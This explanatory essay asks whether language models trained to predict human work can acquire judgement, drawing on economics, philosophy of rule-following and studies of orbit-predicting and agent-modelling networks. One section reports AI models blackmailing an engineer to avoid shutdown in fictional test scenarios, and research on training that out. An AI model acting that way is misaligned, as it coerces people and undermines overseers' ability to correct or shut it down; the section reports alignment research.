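# Can a predictive model learn judgement about what is worth doing?

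## Prediction, imitation and three kinds of judgement

A predictive model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each thing that might come next in its data, such as the next word of a text. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin as predictive models of human writing. Much of their training data is finished human work, such as papers, programs, proofs and records of decisions. Somebody judged that each of these was worth making before it existed. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a model can acquire that judgement by learning to predict the finished work, or only learns what finished work looks like.

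Both sides of the disagreement appeal to how the training works, so that comes first.

### How a predictive model learns

Training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then looks up the token that the human author really wrote and charges a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a text of n tokens the total penalty, called the loss, is

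$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the i-th token. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives the loss as a sum of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) divides by the length of the text and calls next-token prediction "the fundamental training objective" of modern language models. After each batch of text, the software nudges the model's internal numbers in whatever direction would have lowered the loss.

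The formula contains no term for quality. Suppose that 70 per cent of writers who begin with a certain opening go on to propose a small extension of earlier work, and 30 per cent propose something new. If each continuation counts as a single step, a model gets the lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that gave the new proposal 0.9 because it was the better idea would have an average loss of 1.64. The training is imitation in the sense that a model minimises its loss by matching the frequencies of what people wrote.

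Training uses enormous quantities of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training record of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The data set for the main training stage held 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. For the larger model, that stage and two shorter ones after it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

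Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete and not as a command. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then carried on through the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. This isn't an absurd guess at what some web page might contain, but only the first three words are useful as an answer.

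### Why today's assistants are not pure predictors

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further stages of training, which Lambert sorts into three methods.

The first step is instruction fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case instructions paired with good responses. The loss usually stays the same and only the examples change, so the model still predicts text, but the text is much more selectively chosen.

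Preference tuning departs further from prediction. People pick the better of two outputs, over many pairs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the reward model gives each output a score $r$, and the probability that people prefer output A to output B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores the language model's own outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Preference tuning therefore adds human appraisals to the training data, but the reward model is itself a predictive model that predicts people's choices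 instead of text.

The newest method replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. In a simple version, the Self-Taught Reasoner, the model attempts a problem many times and the checker marks each attempt 1 or 0. The developers discard the zeros and train the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. The loss formula is unchanged, but the model now writes the training text and the checker selects it.

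Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, summarises these methods by saying that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and checkable rewards teach judgement. This is a narrow use of "judgement", since a unit test can show that a program works but not whether anybody needed it.

These later stages are short, taking about nine days in the Olmo case compared with 47 for the base model. They still complicate the question, because when a current assistant ranks research ideas well, its skill might come from predicting human work, from the recorded preferences, or from the checker. Even base models no longer cleanly test what prediction of human work can teach. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the second stage of base training to prepare the model for the later stages.

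### One month of computing time, ten experiments

"Judgement about what is worth doing" covers at least three abilities, which an example helps to distinguish. Suppose a research group has ten candidate experiments and a month of computing time, enough to run one. Candidate four repeats last year's experiment with more data, and candidate seven checks whether last year's result was a mistake.

Picking from the list is appraisal, which means judging which of several given options is best. The group has to weigh how likely each experiment is to work and how much it would learn from the result.

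Somebody also had to think of the ten candidate experiments. Perhaps nobody doubted last year's result until one member of the group noticed something odd in the logs. Until then candidate seven did not exist, so the group could not have chosen it, however good they were at ranking. Problem framing is deciding what the problem is before anyone has laid out any options. It limits what appraisal can achieve, since a perfect ranking of ten dull experiments still yields a dull experiment. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a group that listed a thousand candidates more or less at random and ranked them very well might end up with a good problem that nobody had framed.

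Valuing something means holding it as an end of one's own, as opposed to knowing that others do. The group's members want to know whether last year's result is true. An outside consultant who cared only about the fee could learn that about them, rank the ten candidates by their standards and even suggest an eleventh. Whether good judgement requires an end of one's own is disputed, but ranking the candidates requires some end. Candidate four probably goes first if the aim is a quick publication, and candidate seven if the aim is to avoid building five more years of work on an error.

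Researchers use "research taste" to mean the first two abilities applied to research, that is, knowing which questions and approaches deserve effort. Since 2025, several teams have tried to measure it in models.

### The economists' definitions

A group of economists drew a related line well before chat assistants existed. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a chapter that they first circulated in January 2018, start from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action $x$ without knowing the state of the world $\theta$, and receives a payoff $u(x,\theta)$. A prediction is a signal $s$ that improves the decision maker's probabilities for the state, $F(\theta \mid s)$. The best action is the one that achieves

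$$\max_{x} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

Textbooks take the payoff function $u$ as known. Agrawal and colleagues don't, and they define judgement as the costly process of working it out.

Their main illustration is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card transaction. Prediction gives the probability of fraud, and judgement determines the cost of turning away an honest customer and the cost of letting a thief through. A different judgement can change the right decision even when the prediction stays the same. In an invented example, the probability of fraud is 10 per cent and an approved fraud costs the bank 500 dollars, so approving carries an expected loss of 50 dollars. If refusing an honest customer costs 20 dollars, refusing carries an expected loss of only 18 dollars and the bank should refuse. If the insulted customer tends to leave, and the real cost is 100 dollars,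 refusing carries an expected loss of 90 dollars and the bank should approve.

In the formal model, suppose a safe action pays 6 for certain. There are two equally likely states, and in each one a risky action has even odds of paying 10 or 0. A decision maker with neither prediction nor judgement expects 5 from the risky action and so takes the safe 6. Perfect prediction of the state alone doesn't help, because the decision maker still doesn't know what the risky action pays in that state. Judgement means knowing those payoffs. If it is free and complete, it raises the expected payoff to 7 on its own and to 8 when combined with perfect prediction. In this model, a machine that foretold the results of all ten of the research group's experiments would be worthless until somebody worked out what each result was good for.

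Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that judgement "is not a prediction problem", and a footnote adds the assumption that only humans can judge. They give the practical reason that, apart from rudimentary experiments in closed settings, no AI of the time could infer a payoff function that resided in people's heads. They also concede that people can encode judgement in a machine once they know the best action for each state, which is how the chapter explains self-driving cars.

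In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb split judgement in two. Payoff judgement is the ability to know which action to take in a given state, like a doctor who can turn a diagnosis into a treatment. Opportunity judgement is the ability to find problems and possible improvements, and here they borrow a remark from the physicists Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld: "The formation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". In the simplest version of their model, a worker spots an improvement in each period with probability $\gamma$, gains $M$ from carrying it out, and stops when no further improvement comes to mind. The expected value of the whole process is

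$$V = \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}$$

which comes to $M$ when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and to $9M$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Small differences in the ability to see what to do next add up to large differences in output.

Payoff judgement corresponds roughly to appraisal, and opportunity judgement to problem framing, although spotting the next improvement to a product design is a more constrained task than deciding that last year's result needs checking. Valuing has no separate place in the scheme, because someone's payoffs are given from the start and judgement consists of finding out what they are. Agrawal and colleagues now write that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgement, but their basic model holds $\gamma$ fixed when the worker adopts a tool. The finding that opportunity judgement becomes more valuable as tools improve therefore applies more to tools that carry out ideas than to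 tools that also come up with them.

### Can judgement turn into prediction?

The same economists soon doubted that their line between prediction and judgement would last. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb admit that they had defined judgement negatively, as an intervention that nobody can describe. When a person overrules a machine because of some hidden cost, that decision becomes data. With enough such cases, the machine may learn to predict when the cost arises, and at that margin prediction replaces judgement. They also suggest designing machines to prompt people for judgements and learn from them.

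They list several obstacles. Some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to supply enough examples. Other data is unavailable for privacy reasons. The machine also needs a willing human trainer, and workers who expect it to replace them have good reason to sabotage its training. These are all shortages of data, and none is a reason to think judgement could not be predicted if the data existed.

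Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia, took a harder line in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), describing judgement as an intrinsically different problem from prediction, one that "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". Prat's example is a university that trains an algorithm on past admissions. The algorithm may forecast an applicant's grades quite well, but the university wants graduates who will add to its reputation and finances over decades, and nobody knows how grades relate to that. Prat thinks the university can't learn this from more admissions records and needs theory or more qualitative methods.

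By May 2026 Avi Goldfarb had moved the other way. In the podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks* by Justified Posteriors, he said that in principle, with enough data, "you can learn to predict judgment", and that people then move up to higher-level decisions. He credited this idea to Prat's comment, although the printed comment argues nearly the opposite. He again gave scarce data as a limit, along with changing tastes and the impossibility of observing what would have happened otherwise. When one of the hosts objected that humans face that last problem too, Goldfarb agreed.

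Goldfarb argued that if machines' purpose is to serve human wants, then even at the limit they would still need information from humans about what those wants are. A host described a machine that detects a crowd with umbrellas, infers that it is raining and leaves the sprinklers off, when the crowd is actually a protest. Goldfarb called this a failure of prediction. He described judgement as deciding whether dead plants matter enough to justify going outside to look.

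### The two arguments

Stripped down, the case against a predictor having judgement runs as follows.

A1. The output of a predictive model depends only on past examples.

A2. Judging what is worth doing requires more than past examples contain.

A3. Therefore a predictive model cannot judge what is worth doing.

The case for it starts from the same training data.

F1. Artefacts are effects of human judgement.

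F2. Predicting effects well requires modelling their cause.

F3. A model of the cause makes it possible to judge.

F4. Therefore a model that predicts artefacts well enough can judge what is worth doing.

The first argument depends heavily on what "contain" means. If it means "state outright", A2 is easy to accept, since few papers explain why their authors passed over nine other projects. But then A3 doesn't follow, because a learner can infer things that no example states. A3 does follow if "contain" covers everything a learner could infer, but that makes A2 a much stronger claim. Prat's university is an attempt to support this stronger claim with a case where the records seem to leave the payoff open, however cleverly anyone reads them. Read strictly, A1 also leaves out the model's design and the user's request, and for an assistant the "examples" have to include recorded preferences and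 the results of checking programs.

F1 is the safest premise in the second argument, though deadlines, funding and fashion also shape artefacts, and a model that learned what caused a paper would learn those influences along with the judgement. The argument depends more on F2. A model might predict quite well from surface regularities, the way one can forecast tomorrow's weather from today's without any physics, and it is an open question how good prediction has to get before those regularities are no longer enough. Goldfarb suspects that language models do build some model of the world in the course of predicting, but says he knows of no rigorous work on this.

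F3 leaves out a practical step, and its use of "judge" is ambiguous. Even a base model that could tell perfectly which proposal is better would still give the small extension its probability of 0.7, because that is what people write. Something has to make the model report the better option instead of the likelier one. "Judge" could also mean ranking ideas, coming up with them, or caring about what they achieve. A good model of how the research group thinks might well rank the ten experiments as the group would at its best. To come up with candidate seven, the model would also have to reproduce whatever made one member take a second look at the logs. And knowing what the group cares about does not yet mean that the model cares about it too.

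## What following a pattern means, and whether human judgement does more

Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many patterns, so something besides the examples has to determine how a learner continues them. This is true of people as well as machines. Those who claim that a predictive model cannot judge often argue that it only continues patterns, whereas a person looks at the case and judges it. That argument wrongly assumes that the examples have a single pattern for the model to continue.

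### The pupil who adds 2

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who learns to write number series on the order "add 2". The pupil gets every exercise right up to 1,000, but when the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000". All his exercises fit that reading. Telling him to do the same thing every time won't help, because he believes he is already doing so.

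The puzzle doesn't depend on an odd pupil. Take the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and the formula

$$f(n) = 2n + c\,\frac{(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)}{24}$$

For each of the first four terms, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives 2, 4, 6, 8 whatever $c$ is. The fifth term is $10 + c$, which can be any number. The same method works for a longer series if we add more brackets.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned the puzzle on a speaker's own past. Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus":

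$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A woman is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that she used to mean addition by "plus", rather than quus, a function that matches addition on every sum she has done before but gives 5 for this one.

She might reply that she was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one is disposed to give wrong sums, yet she still means addition. The sceptic asked what she should say, and a disposition only determines what she will say. This difference matters for a predictive model because the training loss rewards it for matching what people will write, including their mistakes.

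Nelson Goodman's version, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns evidence about the world. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the second implies that the first emerald mined in 2030 will be blue.

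Goodman argues that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green if not) would need the date to define "green". He prefers "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions, and nobody has used "grue" that way. If he is right, which pattern is correct depends partly on a community's habits, not only on the emeralds.

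Judging what is worth doing does require more than past examples contain, if "more" means whatever selects one continuation over the others. But the same is true of adding 2, and nobody concludes that machines can't add. In this sense, the premise doesn't distinguish people from predictors.

### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant gives a different argument that judgement requires more than rules. He points out that anyone applying a rule must first recognise that the case falls under it. If they used a second rule to recognise this, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on.

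The research group with its ten candidate experiments might adopt the rule "check a surprising result before building on it". Somebody must then decide whether last year's result was surprising. The group could add that a result is surprising if it lies far from earlier results of the same kind, but then somebody must decide which earlier results are of the same kind. At some point a person has to recognise, without a further rule, that a rule applies to the case. Kant calls this ability the power of judgement, a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. He says a doctor may know many excellent rules of medicine and still blunder in applying them to a patient.

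The regress arises only for rules that somebody has to interpret, so a computer that runs on rules could still have this talent. A processor multiplies two numbers without looking up a rule and deciding whether it applies. A trained language model works in the same way, turning text into probabilities through a very long series of multiplications and additions. An engineer can describe every step by a rule, but the model doesn't need to interpret that rule to carry out the step.

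Kant thinks the great benefit of examples is that they sharpen judgement, and he compares them to the walker in which a small child learns to walk. This makes his argument hard to use against machines that learn. It counts far more against programs built from written instructions, such as the medical expert systems of the 1970s, than against a system trained on cases, though it doesn't show that training on cases will succeed.

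### Does good judgement have a pattern to learn?

Moral philosophers have argued about whether good judgement follows any pattern. John McDowell, in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), holds that nobody could write it down as a set of rules. However carefully a kind person drew up rules of kindness, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong, even if she hadn't changed her mind, because the rules never fully captured her understanding of kindness. McDowell uses the "add 2" pupil to attack the assumption that a consistent thinker must be following a formula. Even in arithmetic, he argues, people's confidence that others will continue a series correctly rests on shared ways of responding.

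Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends particularism, the view that moral thinking doesn't depend on principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the core of this view is that a reason in one case "may be no reason at all in another", or may even count on the other side. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. An act's illegality usually counts against doing it, but can count in favour when the aim is to protest against the law. Particularists see no grounds for thinking that moral reasons are any more consistent. If they aren't, even a modest principle such as "breaking a promise always counts against an act" will have exceptions.

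In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied with an argument about learning. They describe someone judging a broken promise. The verdict changes when it emerges that breaking the promise saved a life, and changes back when it emerges that many more people died as a result. Each verdict depends on ordinary descriptive facts. People also learn the word "right" from a finite number of cases, then apply it to new ones in ways others can understand. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described without moral vocabulary, learners would have nothing to pick up from those cases, and applying the word to a new one would be guesswork. So there must be a pattern, even if no one has managed to state it.

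This argument is compatible with Dancy's examples. Suppose that illegality counts against an act when the law is just and in its favour when the law is unjust. The effect of illegality then varies, but the rule is exact, and a machine could learn it from a few dozen cases. Reasons that shift like this make a pattern more complicated, but they don't show that it is missing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particularists answer that an experienced judge knows a range of differences that a feature such as cruelty can make, which lets her recognise new differences in unfamiliar situations. They compare this to knowing the word "and", which joins two claims in most sentences, but not in "two and two make four" or in "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child who is up at midnight. Competent speakers understand all of these uses without relying on a core meaning.

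This is a persuasive description of skilled judgement, but it doesn't explain how a finite education produces the skill, which was the point of the objection. Jackson, Pettit and Smith establish less than generalists might want, because a pattern could exist and still be far too long to serve as a principle, and a good judge might never use it as one. Some particularists make the stronger claim that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies share nothing in natural terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers what he calls a limited defence of this claim against the three critics.

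Whether judgement follows a pattern matters less for a predictive model than one might expect. If there is a pattern, a learner can in principle pick it up from cases. If there isn't, human judges still learned from cases somehow, without a set of rules. Language models also use "and" very well, although nobody gave them a definition of it. Experts can't write down how they judge, which is a serious obstacle to programming a machine with their judgement. It is a much smaller obstacle to training a machine on their decisions, provided that the decisions reveal enough.

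In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell suggests that an outsider who can't enter into a community's concerns may be unable to predict how its members will apply their value words to new cases, because the cases look alike only to someone who grasps those concerns. If he is right, a model without that grasp should do well on familiar cases and go wrong on unfamiliar ones, which can be tested.

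### Three choices and two rules

How a learner treats unfamiliar cases depends on its inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to generalize from the same examples in one way rather than another. Suppose a model learns to score experiments from three recorded choices by a good judge. The records show how many measurements each experiment takes and how many later decisions depend on its result.

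| Choice | Chosen experiment | Rejected experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 measurements, 4 decisions | 20,000 measurements, 1 decision |
| 2 | 80,000 measurements, 5 decisions | 10,000 measurements, 2 decisions |
| 3 | 200,000 measurements, 6 decisions | 90,000 measurements, 3 decisions |

The rules "prefer the bigger experiment" and "prefer the experiment that more depends on" both get all three right, but they give different answers when choosing between two of the research group's candidates. Candidate four repeats last year's experiment with more data, takes 500,000 measurements and affects one decision. Candidate seven checks last year's result for a mistake, takes 5,000 measurements and affects eight decisions.

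Suppose the model scores each experiment as $r = a d + b k$, where $d$ is the number of measurements, $k$ is the number of decisions, and the weights $a$ and $b$ start at zero. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into predicted choices. The first training step moves each weight in proportion to the total difference between the chosen and rejected experiments in the quantity it multiplies. With $d$ counted in tens of thousands, these totals are 3 + 7 + 11 = 21 for measurements and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 for decisions, so $a$ and $b$ are in the ratio 21 to 9. Candidate four leads candidate seven by 49.5 on measurements and trails by 7 on decisions. Since 49.5 × 21 is far more than 7 × 9, the model picks candidate four.

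With $d$ counted in hundreds of thousands, the ratio is 2.1 to 9 and candidate four's lead on measurements is 4.95. Since 4.95 × 2.1 is about 10, which is less than 7 × 9 = 63, the model picks candidate seven. Further training on the same three choices never changes the model's pick under either unit. The experiments and the judge's choices were the same both times, so the answer changed only because of the unit of measurement, which reflects no opinion about research.

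More data helps only if it includes cases where the two rules predict different choices. A thousand more records like these three wouldn't help distinguish the rules, but one in which the judge chose a small experiment with a lot at stake would be strong evidence against "prefer the bigger experiment". Testing on the same kind of records as the training data can't distinguish the rules either, so tests of research taste need to include records from new years and new fields.

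No learning method can avoid inductive bias, a tendency to favour some rules over others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem by David Wolpert that says, roughly, that if any rule could have produced the data, no learning method beats any other on average. A method does better than chance only on the rules it favours. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model's inductive bias extends the examples as a good judge would than to ask whether the model merely follows patterns.

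### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues measured this in a case where the right answer is known. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from geometric regularities, such as their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton later found laws of motion and gravitation that explain the ellipses and apply to much else. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did also learns any part of Newton's laws.

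They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and turned the positions into sequences of 1,000 observations. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position in these sequences. The model had 109 million adjustable numbers and trained on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems outside its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

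Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies determine how they move next. The team made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a simple function of those quantities. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set and examined its outputs for other orbits. A model with a bias towards Newton's quantities would treat two orbits alike when their masses, positions and velocities were alike. But the copies often gave similar outputs for very different orbits, and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

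A second test was more direct. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the true strength of the gravitational force in thousands of solar systems, and then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the model's answers on others. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance doesn't even appear. For comparison, the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that bases each answer on the two most similar known cases. From its answers, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

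An orbit around a far heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so the test may seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the model only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did about as badly. The comparison with Newton is still a little unfair, since he also knew about falling bodies and tides.

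Models trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello proposed a legal next move more than 99 per cent of the time. When researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The model had recovered about as much of the board as predicting the next move required. A model trained on scientific papers could likewise learn only as much of their authors' judgement as predicting the next word requires.

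The Othello experiments also produced some evidence on the other side. The researchers gave the models new tasks that depend on the board, such as reporting whether black or white had more tiles. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves got this right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch. So learning to predict moves had taught the model a good deal that carried over to the new task, even though the team's measures of inductive bias showed no clear grasp of the board.

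The orbit result shows that excellent prediction of effects does not guarantee a model of their cause, so the argument for predictors cannot assume that one leads to the other. It does not establish a limit on all predictive models. The team also tried three chat assistants from mid-2025 on a smaller version of the force problem, mostly with poor results, but it used only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three. Vafa and colleagues also cite a network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbits after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the plain transformer failed and argues that inductive biases guide which model of the world such a network learns.

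### Right answers with and without reasons

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran into the same difficulty when they tried to train good conduct, which, unlike gravity, has no known formula. In 2025 the company reported that AI models in fictional scenarios sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the comparisons used ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, so the model was still learning by predicting text.

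The team first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. Next they produced new transcripts under extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. In a third data set, the user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma, and asks the assistant for advice.

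| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Right action in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Right action with ethical reasoning, same kind of scenario | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

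Every example in the 15 per cent row showed the assistant doing the right thing in a situation very similar to the test. But those examples fit both "turn down offers that look like this one" and "don't coerce or deceive people to get your way", so they can't show which rule the assistant was following. A written reason rules out many of the rules that fit the actions alone. A note in the judge's records that she chose an experiment because four decisions depended on it would do much the same.

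That reading fits the numbers, but others are possible because the transcripts with reasons were also better written in other ways. Advice alone wasn't enough either. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to match the company's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate went back up to 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why their methods work.

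Results further from the test are better evidence about inductive bias. On a broader automated audit, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour, training on scenarios like the test brought no improvement, and the model trained on advice did best. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on the imitation scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The blackmail test alone would have missed this misbehaviour.

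The team also tried teaching principles through documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and in separate runs the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker results from a related approach, which trains a model on documents about good or bad AI behaviour before the final stages of training. The effects appeared in tests that resembled the documents and tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored roughly the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard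 to say that documents about good behaviour reliably produce it.

The problem remained open even at Anthropic at the end of the year. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already found a small example of this in one of their test scenarios, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

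## Why predicting human work may require modelling the judgement behind it

An author's aims affect many parts of a text. A researcher who wants to publish quickly and one who wants to find an error will choose different experiments, run different checks, put different results in the abstract and raise different concerns in the last paragraph. A model that could infer the researcher's aim from the first page would predict the second more accurately. This is the main reason to think that predicting human work well requires some model of the judgement behind it.

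### Checkers and extenders

Let $g$ stand for an author's aims. By the rules of probability, the best prediction of what comes next is

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_{g} P(\text{next} \mid g, \text{text so far})\; P(g \mid \text{text so far})$$

The first term in the sum is the chance that an author with aims $g$ would continue this way. The second is the chance that this author has those aims, given the text so far.

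Suppose half the authors in a field are checkers, who want to know whether earlier results hold up, and half are extenders, who want to build on them. A checker mentions an oddity in last year's data with probability 0.8, and an extender with probability 0.2. A checker then proposes repeating the old measurement with probability 0.9, and an extender with probability 0.3.

Before reading anything, a model should give the repeat measurement a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the first page mentions the oddity, the chance that the author is a checker rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the prediction becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A model that stayed at 0.6 would have an average loss of 0.60 on such pages, compared with 0.53 for one that used the oddity. Training therefore pushes the model towards using it.

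The model need not represent types of author here, though, because it could just memorise that the repeat measurement follows the oddity 78 per cent of the time. That works for one clue, but twenty yes-or-no clues have more than a million combinations, most of which will never appear in the training data. It is much simpler to keep a running estimate of the odds that the author is a checker. If every clue is as informative as the oddity, and the clues are unrelated apart from their link to the author's type, the model only has to multiply the odds by four for each clue that is present and divide by four for each that is absent.

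Inferring the author's aims is a compact way to predict a long and varied text, so a model with limited capacity has some reason to learn to do this. But Newton's laws are also a compact way to predict orbits, and the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues didn't learn them.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, tried the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, and nothing in it identifies the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles to predict what came next.

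The network's internal numbers contained the missing information. A simple classifier that read those numbers partway through an article could identify the type of author 98 per cent of the time. The network also used this information. When Andreas set its internal state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote that type's propositions 89 per cent of the time.

Real text has produced similar results. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

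Another experiment used questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A language model of the time answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions. So the model could give more truthful answers than it did by default, and a description of the author was enough to bring out some of them.

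Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer "approximate, partial representations" of authors' beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the models write. The examples support this claim, but they are much simpler than research taste. Whether somebody liked a pair of trousers is a single fact that affects the whole review, and the encyclopedia's authors only list their beliefs.

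### The model is not the author

The pseudonymous writer janus, in the essay *Simulators* (2022), put more weight on the difference between a model and the people it predicts. According to the Astral Codex Ten article *Janus' Simulators*, janus compares a language model working out how texts unfold to a physics simulation working out how events unfold under physical law. In one of janus's stories, a user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The first time, the model was only continuing a text in which somebody had asked a question.

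If janus is right, the model can simulate a careful researcher or a careless one, depending on the text so far, and is not tied to either. It would then be a mistake to ask whether the model itself has good judgement.

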